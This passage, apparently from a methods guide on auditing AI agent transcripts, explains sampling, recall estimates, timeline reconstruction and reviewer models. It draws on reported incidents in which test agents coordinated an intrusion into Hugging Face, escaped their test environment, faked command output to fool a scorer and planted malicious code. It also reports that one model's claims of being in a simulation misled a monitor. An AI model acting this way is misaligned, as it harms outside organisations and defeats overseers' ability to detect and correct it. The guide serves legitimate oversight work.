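The set was also far from complete. METR tested it on the second visit by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and having an AI agent trace each one back to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched for the same fifteen in more detail and found the writers of six, so METR's tracing had missed some.

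OpenAI then repeated the test with a larger sample. It drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25 per cent of those to the 285 transcripts. Allowing for some missed traces, the 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected for signs of the attack, contained roughly 25 to 30 per cent of the messages about it. METR had already proposed a broader set on 3 August, but OpenAI had preferred to continue with the existing one because reconstructing the rest would take time. After seeing these results, OpenAI collected a fuller set and invited the researchers back.

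For the new set, OpenAI took every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the board's storage area followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The set partly overlapped with the old one, which is why METR's total was about 1,300.

The rule did not refer to Hugging Face, so the set included agents that read the board and ignored the attack as well as those that led it. METR could now calculate a participation rate. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents, or 58 per cent, took part. Among the 533 agents that were active on the board around the time of the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it started, more than 90 per cent joined. The 58 per cent figure is lower because it also counts agents that were not active on the board at the time.

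METR repeated the tracing test with another 100 random messages. The analysis agent found the exact command that had written 93 of them. For six others, it found the agent that had posted the message, or whose automated script probably had, but not the exact moment. It could not trace the last one. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, but contained only a bit over 90 per cent of that activity because many transcripts had gaps.

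With 99 successes in 100, the best estimate is 99 per cent, but chance alone could produce that result if the true figure were as low as about 95. METR's wording is therefore reasonable, if slightly generous. A more important limit is that the test sampled messages, so it was more likely to include agents that posted a lot. It could not include an agent that read the board and joined the attack without posting.

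The agents also had ways to communicate outside the board. OpenAI estimates that at least 95 per cent of their unauthorised communication through the package service went through this one storage area, and agents passed some files through outside services. METR's scans suggest that these other channels carried a small minority of the relevant traffic, but an agent that used only those channels would not match the rule.

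### Estimating the number of missed cases

Two measures describe how well a search works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases. Recall is the share of true cases that the search finds. Suppose the pharmacy runs its keyword search over the 12,000 summarised conversations. It flags 1,500, and the staff read them and confirm 60 cases. The precision is 60 out of 1,500, or 4 per cent. The staff notice low precision straight away, because they have to read the other 1,440. To calculate recall they need the number of cases the search missed:

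recall = 60 / (60 + missed cases)

To estimate how many cases the search missed, the staff read a random sample of 2,000 of the 10,500 conversations it did not flag. They find 20 cases, or 1 per cent, which suggests that the search missed about 105 in total. It therefore found an estimated 60 of 165 cases, a recall of 36 per cent. Allowing for sampling error, the number of missed cases could plausibly be between about 64 and 162, and the recall between 27 and 48 per cent. That whole range is below 50 per cent, so the pharmacy can conclude that its keyword search missed more than half the cases.

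Suppose the harness had not logged which conversations it summarised. The staff would have to draw their 2,000 from all 198,500 unflagged conversations, most of which could not contain the fault, and would expect to find about one case. One case in 2,000 scales up to about 99 missed cases, with a plausible range of about 3 to 550. After the same amount of reading, the staff could only place recall somewhere between 10 and 96 per cent.

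When cases are rare, the investigator should group the transcripts by how likely they are to contain a case, then sample within each group. Anthropic did something similar when it searched Mythos 5's training for reckless or dishonest acts that the model had excused as taking place in a simulation. It sampled training episodes from each family of tasks and weighted the results by the family's size. It estimated the overall rate at about 0.025 per cent, or one episode in 4,000, with the cases concentrated in certain tasks that involved operating a computer. A simple random sample of 2,000 episodes would more likely than not have contained no cases.

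A sample that contains no cases still gives some information. If the true share of cases is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

If an investigator reads 300 random transcripts and finds no cases, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true share of cases is below about 1 per cent. This is the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of transcripts read. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

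Anthropic's second search left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. Suppose an auditor read a random 3,000 of these and found no attacks. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one attack in 1,000 transcripts, or 472,000 across the unflagged set. This limit assumes that the auditor would recognise every attack in the sample. If the auditor would miss half of them, the limit doubles.

The figure of 472,000 is an upper limit based on the sample alone, not an estimate of how many organisations Claude attacked without anyone noticing. Other evidence, including the first scan, suggests that the true number is far smaller. Random sampling can't do much to confirm this, because the auditor would have to read about 14 million random transcripts and find no cases to bring the limit down to 100. That is more than the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed.

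The four known incidents offer another test, since the second search found all of them. If a search has recall *r* and the cases are independent, it will find all four with probability *r*⁴. This is still 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.47, so the result rules out very little above that. To show a recall of at least 90 per cent by the same standard, an auditor would need 29 known cases and would have to find every one. Showing at least 95 per cent would require finding all of 59 known cases.

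Even a limit of 47 per cent is higher than the evidence supports. Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, and any competent designer would have made sure that it caught them. All four also came from tests built by the same outside company, so they may have shared features that an attack in another setting would lack. Counting the seven runs separately would raise the limit to 65 per cent without justification, because four of them attacked the same company in the same exercise, and a search that catches one of those four will probably catch the rest.

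The second search's recall for serious incidents may well be close to 100 per cent, but the four incidents are too few, and too familiar to the people who designed the search, to confirm this.

### Planted cases and second searches

One remedy is for someone who is not running the search to write or generate more transcripts that contain the behaviour and hide them among the real ones. The share of these planted transcripts that the search finds is an estimate of its recall. The pharmacy could plant 59 invented conversations in which a summary drops the strength of a medicine, including some with brand names and spelling mistakes. Its keyword search would fail this test, and the staff would see which wordings it had missed.

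The planted cases have to resemble the real ones, which is harder for agents than for a pharmacy. Anthropic has since built simulated versions of its incidents to test newer models, but transcripts from these may not be realistic enough to plant. A simulated attack may use made-up network addresses, so a scan for public addresses could treat it differently from a real attack. Planted cases that are easy to find would also make any search look good.

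If the auditor adds planted cases to the collected transcripts just before the reader starts, they test only whether the reader detects them. The batch that Anthropic missed in July was never collected, so planting cases this way would not have revealed the problem. To test coverage as well, the auditor would have to stage harmless incidents in a variety of test environments and let the company's ordinary systems store the transcripts. If some of those transcripts never reach the search, the collection has a gap.

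Another remedy is to search twice, using methods that have as little in common as possible, and compare the results. Suppose the pharmacy also asks its branches to check their records of calls from parents, and they find 44 cases. The keyword search had found 16 of these, or 36 per cent. If it found the same share of all cases, its 60 cases imply a total of about 165 (60 × 44/16). Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

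The calculation works only if the second search is no more likely to find a case the first one found than any other case. In practice both searches tend to find the obvious cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Anthropic's two searches are an extreme example. The first found three incidents, and the second found those three and one more, which would give an estimated total of four. But the second search was designed to find the incidents Anthropic already knew about, so the overlap is almost no evidence of what both may have missed.

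A better second search would use different evidence. For attacks over the internet, the obvious choice is the network's record of connections, which doesn't depend on what the model wrote or on whether anyone stored the transcript. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A logged connection to an outside company reveals a failure of coverage if no transcript in the search accounts for it, and a failure of detection if the reader had passed the matching transcript as harmless.

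These methods also work on customer traffic, but coverage is much harder to achieve. A company can list every run of its own tests, but it will have deleted many customer conversations or never stored them. Billing records may show how many requests there were. If a company handled ten million requests and can search only six million, it should say that its findings cover only those six million. It could plant cases or have a model read a random sample without showing staff any customer's conversation, although someone would still need permission to check what the model reported.

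### AISI's 122 runs

Most of these problems shrink when there are few enough transcripts to review them all. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes such a case. The institute (AISI) had been testing how well seven models could break into two simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks off. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff traced it to Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a GitHub project. AISI stopped the tests and reviewed all 122 runs.

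It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs, which is 8.2 per cent of runs (95 per cent Wilson interval, about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent). AISI gives enough detail to separate the results by model, and the intervals below use the same formula.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions | Rate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% (11% to 35%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% (0.5% to 15%) |
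| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) |

The rate varies widely between models, so a different mix of models in the same tests could have produced an overall rate of 3 per cent or 20 per cent. The zero in the last row comes from only 44 runs across the other five models, so their true rate could be several per cent.

The intervals in the table understate the uncertainty because they assume that the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these, so some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may have gone wrong partly because an earlier one had. AISI describes most of the activity as a single sustained effort by one agent, with a few related actions elsewhere.

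That also makes the 19 actions hard to interpret. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows the most serious case. The case includes the malicious code, emails to two of the project's maintainers under invented names, five file transfers and a second false account that vouched for the code. An investigator could count this as one attack or a dozen acts. The number of affected runs is easier to compare with other tests.

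AISI reviewed all 122 runs with a combination of automated scanning and expert manual analysis. A person may not have read every transcript in full, and the automated scanning could have missed something. In a set this small, such misses matter less. If the review had overlooked one bad run in five, the true rate would be about 10 per cent instead of 8, which is well within the interval. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. That set will be larger, and the reviewers will have no Tor alert to start from.

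## Reconstructing events and checking the record

The library's director wants to know whether the agent deleted the records before or after the nightly database backup at 02:40. The library can restore the nine twins from that backup only if it ran before the deletion. The auditor has the right transcript, which contains every command in order, but its only clock times are the start of the run at 02:00 and the end at 03:10.

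The auditor therefore has to build a timeline, a list of events in order with a time and a source for each.

### Putting actions in order

A transcript shows the order of one agent's actions. To find when they happened, the auditor looks for actions that were also logged by a system with a clock. Suppose the database logs reads but not deletions. It logged two of the agent's reads, at 02:31 and 02:47, and the delete command comes between them in the transcript. About 40 per cent of the transcript text between the two reads comes before the deletion. If the agent worked at a steady pace, it deleted the records at about 02:37, three minutes before the backup.

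That estimate is weak, because agents don't work at a steady pace and one slow command can take ten minutes. The log entries show only that the deletion happened between 02:31 and 02:47, and the backup started within that interval. The timeline should give the interval and mark 02:37 as an inference. The auditor can settle the question by opening the backup and looking for the twins.

METR and Redwood faced the same problem with about 1,300 transcripts, which had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. It considers the method reasonably well validated but warns that its charts may contain small errors.

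Twenty checks are enough to expose a method that is usually wrong, but they can miss occasional large errors. Even if all 20 estimates had been close, up to 14 per cent of the others could be far off, by the same 95 per cent standard as the rule of three. That error rate is acceptable for a chart of activity by the hour, but not for deciding which of two agents acted first when their estimated times are a few minutes apart.

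Messages can establish the order of events more firmly than estimated times can, because an agent can't read a message before another agent has written it. METR traced messages on the agents' shared board back to their writers and forward to their readers, and relied heavily on these links. For example, early on 11 July one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. A second agent reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents then switched to the attack. To claim that this post led a particular agent to join, an auditor has to find the post in that agent's transcript and check that the agent's first action against Hugging Face comes later. Even then, the agent may have had another reason to join.

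Links between messages can also show who was organising the work. One agent gave assignments to many others, which passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found that 9 had received an assignment that started with this agent (30 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of about 17 to 48 per cent).

Auditors can easily misidentify agents. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the messages, and METR at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On its third visit to OpenAI, METR learned that it was an agent's name, usually the organiser's. The agent that had started the board used a version of the same name. An auditor should therefore identify agents by the run they belong to and treat the names they choose as clues.

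Some events on a timeline will have no known explanation. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents in two batches stopped at the same moment, including all the central coordinators METR had identified in the attack. METR doesn't know why. If the timeline omitted this, a reader might conclude from the drop in activity that the agents had abandoned Hugging Face as a target.

### What a recorded action proves

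A transcript proves only that the harness stored certain text. The text usually matches what happened, but it can differ even if nobody has tampered with the record. Suppose the library's database had finished deleting the records just as the network failed. The transcript would contain the delete command followed by "connection lost", and a reader would probably conclude that the deletion had failed. A transcript can also suggest that something happened when it didn't. For example, an agent may write "I have emailed the affected members" when the transcript contains no command that sends an email.

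The stored text may also describe things that never existed. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, warns that Hugging Face's responders had to work through more than 17,000 events mixed with agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits (tools that hide an intruder's presence on a computer). An investigator who took all of this literally would look for damage that nobody had done. SANS recommends rebuilding affected computers from clean copies rather than trying to reconstruct an attack path that may be partly imaginary. That is sensible for restoring a service, but the owner still needs the reconstruction to find out what the intruder took.

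The model's supplier has even less direct evidence when a business uses the model through an API, because the business's own software typically runs the tools and sends the results back as text. The supplier's transcript of the pharmacy's assistant would contain the leaflet text that the pharmacy's software sent back, but only the pharmacy could check whether it matched the leaflet in its database. In its tests, OpenAI ran both the model and the computers that carried out the model's commands, so it could look for further evidence on those computers.

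### Missing and altered transcripts

Each of OpenAI's agents worked in a container, an isolated workspace on a computer. Containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest activity from the agent's transcript and memory but not the messages it had posted on the board. The board could therefore contain a message that was missing from both the transcript and the memory of the agent that wrote it. Resets partly explain why most of METR's transcripts have small gaps. Some transcripts also seem to stop early, and METR does not know how many.

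A gap in a transcript can mislead an auditor who doesn't know it is there. If an agent posts stolen passwords and a reset then erases that action from its transcript, the agent will look as though it wasn't involved. METR's tracing of messages partly guards against this, because a message with no matching action in any transcript suggests a gap. But it would miss an erased action that left no trace outside the transcript.

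Agents also altered some records on purpose. METR found faked command output in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its set. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had solved the task, although OpenAI had not set one up. In the reasoning METR saw, agents were always trying to fool this scorer and never mentioned human readers. All the alterations METR found were small tests and easy to spot.

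The figure of 96 is a minimum. The search missed some cases METR knew about, including alterations by the agent that had started the main message board, and METR thinks the true number is somewhat higher. METR also looked for subtler alterations, and for transcripts in which an agent had changed many records to achieve some further goal. It found neither, but couldn't rule them out, because a successful alteration might leave no trace in the transcript.

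METR nevertheless thinks that large undetected alterations are unlikely. It argues that the crude tests it saw were far from an alteration that removes all evidence of itself, and that if agents had progressed from one to the other, some should have left cases of intermediate severity. METR saw none. It also saw no messages on the board announcing such an alteration, though it did not search for them thoroughly.

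This argument has some force because the agents developed their methods in stages and shared them. Dozens of agents tried them out, and it would be odd if all of them went from clumsy tests to perfect concealment with nothing in between. But the argument depends on how well METR's search could detect the cases in between. Suppose there were five. If the search had an 80 per cent chance of spotting each one, it would miss all five about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). If the chance was only 30 per cent, it would miss all five 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). It would miss them all more often if they shared a feature that the search was bad at recognising.

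Nobody has measured that chance, but the search missed some simple cases, so the chance probably wasn't close to 100 per cent. METR could measure it by planting moderate alterations in copies of some transcripts.

The argument is also weaker for events after METR's study period. OpenAI reports that agents gained much wider control of its research systems between 13 and 19 July, which could have given them new ways to change stored records. An agent with that access might have made a large alteration without leaving intermediate cases. METR's conclusion is reasonable for the days it covers, but it is a judgement about likelihood and does not establish that the transcripts are intact.

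### Records the agents could not reach

The best way to check a transcript is to compare it with a record on a system that the agent couldn't write to. A network log lists the times and destinations of connections, though it usually omits their contents. Outside services, such as cloud providers and package registries, may have logs of logins, uploads and downloads. The organisation that suffered the intrusion can often see which files the intruder opened.

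An auditor has to check that these records were out of the agents' reach. The message board was separate from the transcripts, which made it useful for checking them. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had administrator rights over the computers that ran it. METR found agents had sometimes tried to delete or edit messages, but saw no attempt succeed. It thinks agents probably didn't change the board in any important way, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

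OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face by comparing records in this way. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face replied that during its own investigation it had already replaced two of the credentials and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Matching credentials alone might have had another explanation, since they were already exposed on the internet, but matches on the credentials, the server name and the storage account together are much harder to explain by coincidence.

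HiddenLayer, a third-party security company, also collected evidence from two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data. Using only public sources, it catalogued 544 of the files and retrieved 510. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the upload times run from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning. The agents could not alter HiddenLayer's copies afterwards, so the copies are good evidence of what the agents uploaded and when. They cover less than nine hours of an attack that lasted more than four days, so they can't be used to rule out activity at other times.

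An auditor can't rely on affected organisations to raise the alarm, though Hugging Face did. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed Claude's intrusion. PyPI, the public registry where Claude published its malicious package, automatically removed it after about an hour. The removal limited the damage but did not alert Anthropic that one of its models had written the package.

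An organisation that failed to notice an intrusion may still have logged it. Once Anthropic shares the addresses and times in the transcript, the organisation can search its logs for them. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic sent its first notifications on 27 July. By then, an organisation that Claude attacked in April would have deleted most of that month's entries if it keeps logs for 90 days.

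### Comparing three accounts of the same attack

Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* on 27 July 2026, a month before the reports by OpenAI and METR. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a post by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes long passages from it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs that the agents had left on a rented computer workspace outside Hugging Face. The actions date from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and Hugging Face matched many of them to logs from its own platform.

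These sources aren't equally independent. The agents had full control of the rented workspace, so they could have altered its logs. Hugging Face's platform logs are a better check, although the agents also reached parts of that platform. Hugging Face cites OpenAI's public statement for the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment, so the agreement between the two companies' accounts of the escape isn't additional evidence.

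All three accounts agree that the agents' access to Hugging Face ended on 13 July. Hugging Face reported cutting it off that day, and the last agent action it recovered is from that afternoon. OpenAI dates the last meaningful attack to the same day, and METR found the transcripts consistent with that date. This is strong corroboration, because Hugging Face controlled the access and METR was reading records that OpenAI held. Hugging Face's and METR's accounts are also consistent about when the intrusion began. Hugging Face says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. Counting back from the last recovered action gives the early hours of 11 July, when, according to METR's timeline, an agent first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

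The accounts give different dates for the agents' access to Hugging Face's source code because they describe different actions. OpenAI says that on 13 July the agents used a credential to open the repositories and modify one of them. *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's timeline by the technology company Intelliway, reports that at 23:08 UTC on 12 July the agents created a credential that let them change the code. If they created the credential before midnight and used it afterward, both dates are right. An auditor would need the logged times of both actions to confirm this. Until then, the timeline should list them as separate events.

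Hugging Face and METR also described the attacker differently. Hugging Face described an autonomous agent that repeatedly had to restart in a fresh workspace, rebuilt its tools each time and carried on. METR counted about 700 agents, many of which shared tools and results through the board. To Hugging Face, hundreds of agents sharing their work could look much like one persistent agent. The transcripts are better evidence of the number of agents, because each contains a single agent's run.

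Transcripts that include an agent's reasoning are also better evidence of its purpose than its actions alone. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agent hoped to find the test's reference solutions there and was trying to cheat. METR, which had the agents' reasoning text, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents did open five datasets of solutions, which fits either explanation.

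Some of METR's transcripts stop early, so the drop in activity it saw on 12 July could have come partly from missing data. But Hugging Face's logs also show a drop, from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 the next day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The attack probably slowed by about half, although Hugging Face's record is also incomplete.

### How to word a finding

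A reader of an audit needs to know how well the evidence supports each finding. The auditor can attach one of four labels to each:

| Label | Meaning | Example from the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A stored record contains it, and nobody has checked it against another source | One agent's transcript contains a command and its output |
| Corroborated | A separate record that the agents could not have altered agrees | The agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July |
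| Inferred | No record contains it directly, and the auditor has worked it out from other evidence | An agent took a particular action at about 16:00 on 11 July |
| Not excluded | The auditor found no sign of it, but the search could have missed it | Agents made subtle alterations to some transcripts |

A report should give the evidence behind each inferred finding and describe the search behind each finding that something is not excluded. "No evidence" is hard to interpret without that description. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first statement on the attack, said that the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and had verified its published software packages as clean. The claim about the packages is stronger because it reports the result of a check, whereas Hugging Face could have made the claim about the models after examining all of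 them or only a few.

OpenAI confirmed that agents had replaced a trusted file in its package service with one of their own, but said only that it had found no evidence of any other process running the new file. How reassuring that is depends on whether running the file would have left a log entry, and whether OpenAI still had the log. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such statements "bounded findings" and points out that a company that sees no bulk extraction in the logs it reviewed can't conclude that nothing left its systems.

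The auditor should also make clear who checked a finding. METR's report says that agents tried to create accounts on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI "stated" it had not observed any successes. That wording shows that METR is passing on OpenAI's claim. A later summary that said only that the agents had created no accounts would present the claim as an established fact.

Labels can change as evidence arrives, so each finding needs a date. On 16 July Hugging Face was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data, and it was right to leave the question open. By 27 July it could report that the agents had opened the five datasets of test solutions, and that it knew of no other customer content they had accessed.

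## Using language models to read the transcripts

The pharmacy's staff could read a sample of 2,000 short conversations, but nobody could have read the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, many of which were millions of tokens long. Even if each contained only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. By the researchers' third visit, OpenAI was letting them send a model up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to process the same text in under four minutes.

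Auditors give much of the reading to a reviewer model, a language model that reads transcripts and labels what it finds. A reviewer model can miss evidence, mislabel it or report evidence that isn't there, so auditors have to measure its errors before relying on its counts.

### Setting up a reviewer

Suppose the pharmacy wants a reviewer model to read the 12,000 conversations that its software summarised. A good instruction would define a case as a conversation in which the customer gave the strength of a medicine, the summary left it out, and the assistant then gave a dose that was wrong for that strength. It would also include examples of a case and a near miss, such as one where the assistant noticed the gap and asked for the strength again. If the instruction were only "Find unsafe answers", the model would have to make up its own definition of unsafe.

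The reviewer also needs facts that the transcript may not contain, such as a table of correct doses. *POIROT* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in multi-agent systems, points out that a model used as a judge must be an expert on the system it judges, which makes a good judge hard to reuse for other systems.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) collected advice on this work from several organisations, including AISI, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They recommend reading some transcripts before writing any criteria, and warn that it is tempting to rush or skip this step. They also say that much of what the field knows comes from informal experiments, so their advice reflects experience more than tested rules.

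Some of the problems they describe are basic. A reviewer model sometimes carries on with the task in the transcript instead of grading it. For example, the pharmacy's reviewer might answer the father's question about paracetamol. Its instructions should say that its job is to grade, and mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends. A reviewer may also refuse to read the material. METR had trouble with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks until OpenAI gave it access to a version of the model without them. If the auditor's software records a refusal as "nothing found", it will hide the transcripts that most need reading.

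Dubois and colleagues advise asking the reviewer to explain its label before giving it and to cite the relevant lines, because reviewers sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript. If the reviewer quotes those lines, ordinary software can check that the quotation appears in the transcript. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the reviewer misinterpreted or important lines that it missed.

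Models also tend to miss things in the middle of a long text, so long transcripts are usually cut into pieces. But in the father's conversation, the strength and the dose were eleven messages apart, and a cut between them would leave two pieces that both look harmless. The pharmacy would do better to give the reviewer only the customer's messages, the summary and the final answer, all together.

People then label a sample by hand, ideally without seeing the reviewing model's labels, and compare the two sets. The sample has to include both conversations the model passed and ones it flagged. One careful person can decide whether a dose was wrong, but several people should label the sample if the question is whether an agent was reckless, because they will often disagree.

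A second reviewer model can help find doubtful cases, since a person should look at any transcript on which the two reviewers disagree. Agreement is harder to interpret because the reviewers may make the same mistakes. If each misses 20 per cent of cases and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 4 per cent, but the second adds nothing if they misread the same conversations. Dubois and colleagues note that models sometimes favour text from themselves or similar models, so the second reviewer should come from a different developer if the auditor is allowed to share the transcripts.

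### Tools for transcript analysis

Software now supports much of this work. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. CAISI had already used models to find agents cheating in its own evaluations, and it advised on Scout's features. Scout puts transcripts in a database, searches them with programs called scanners, and compares the scanners' labels with human labels. A scanner can be a keyword search or a model with written instructions.

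Dubois and colleagues used a language model to look for refusals in transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges on which the tested model had scored unexpectedly badly. They suspected that it was refusing some tasks. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models word their refusals in many ways. They replaced the search with a language-model classifier that sorted whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 samples that a researcher had labelled, the classifier chose the right category 99 per cent of the time.

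That is an excellent score, though refusal is one of the easier behaviours to recognise. The paper names the scanner model as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which one produced the score. This matters because the paper advises validating the scanner again whenever the model changes. After checking the results, the researchers widened one category to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible. They then tested the revised scanner against their existing validation set. A fresh set would have been a stronger test, because they had used the old one to decide what to change.

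Dubois and colleagues also cite Docent, a tool that the research organisation Transluce introduced in 2025. They credit Transluce with finding a problem in AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Some error messages showed the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that it was being tested. An auditor who looked only at the agents' actions would have missed this and might have drawn the wrong conclusion from their good behaviour.

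Two newer projects build on Scout. *Transect* (2026) describes software that outlines an agent's activities during one long run and links the outline to the transcript, so that a person can check a summary without searching for its source. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that labels whether a model's final answer follows from its written reasoning. Its instructions require the reviewer to separate ideas the model was only exploring from its conclusions. They also forbid claims about what went on inside the model, which is sensible because the reviewer sees only text.

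### METR's analysis agents

METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis at OpenAI. They gave questions to "analysis agents", which often ran large groups of sub-agents. This was the main reason for the $400,000 bill. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than three researchers could check. The researchers did not have time to go through much of the final analysis for three of the twelve searches they ran over the whole set.

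The analysis agents made several mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent asked to look for any interesting events made many claims that turned out to be unfounded when checked, though it also found some real conflicts between agents. One search dated a case of tampering to before the message board existed, and METR thinks that date is wrong.

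A person who knows when the board began can quickly spot the last of these mistakes. The missing data was harder to notice, because a chart with half its data can look complete. METR expects there are other errors it has not found.

METR could work around some of its classifier's weaknesses. For example, the classifier was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scorer directly from attempts to tamper with the logs, so METR combined the two categories in its chart. This made the chart less detailed but more likely to be right.

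A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first account might have *overstated* the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission and, for all the agent knew, the repository's owner might have too.

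So the second review was less accurate than the first. It used the same model and had the same weakness. This weakness likely arises because most of what a reviewer reads in such a transcript is the agent's own account of events, in which the agent justifies each step. METR worries that, as a result, the anecdotes in its report may be too charitable about deception and make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

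GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, so some of the transcripts it reviewed came from its own runs. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, and thought that reading so many transcripts of agents working together against the rules might have made it more inclined to protect those agents. METR found no specific case of lying, but was not confident that it would have recognised one.

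The errors METR describes can be explained without deception. An auditor doesn't have to determine whether deception was involved, because the precaution is the same either way. A second model that took no part in the incident should review a sample of the transcripts, and people should read the cases where the two models disagree. If the transcripts contain a company's secrets, the second model would probably have to run on that company's premises.

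METR defends its use of AI on the grounds that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without it. It also says that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Both claims are plausible. The defence is strongest for finding leads, because a person can check a lead before relying on it. It is weakest for general impressions that METR formed from summaries it could not verify.

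METR's better-supported results have a check that doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement. For example, analysis agents helped write the software that estimated when each action took place, but METR could test it without trusting those agents. It hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared each with the software's estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The known times tend to cluster, so the test is less informative about stretches of a transcript with few of them, where errors can reach hours.

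### When the agent's reasoning misleads the reviewer

Anthropic had a similar problem with a system that reviews transcripts after the fact. Claude Opus 4.8 reads a transcript and flags actions, and a second stage filters the flags. Anthropic built the system mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also expects it to catch unusually reckless behaviour. It tested the system on the three incidents it had disclosed in July.

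The system would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the three. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written again and again that its environment was a simulation, and this persuaded the monitor that the activity was permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The evidence had been in the actions all along. (Whether Mythos 5's reasoning reflected what drove its actions is a separate question. It would have misled the monitor in either case.)

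The incident with the internal research model is a reason not to remove the reasoning every time. The monitor would have caught that incident, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm. The monitor flagged none of the user's messages, tool calls or tool results. Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from these alone that the model had harmed anyone.

An auditor should therefore run the reviewer twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person read any transcript where the results differ widely. A jump from 1 to 50 per cent would have been a clear warning. Running the reviewer twice doubles the cost of the review, but the extra cost would be minor for the small number of transcripts in which an agent reached an outside system.

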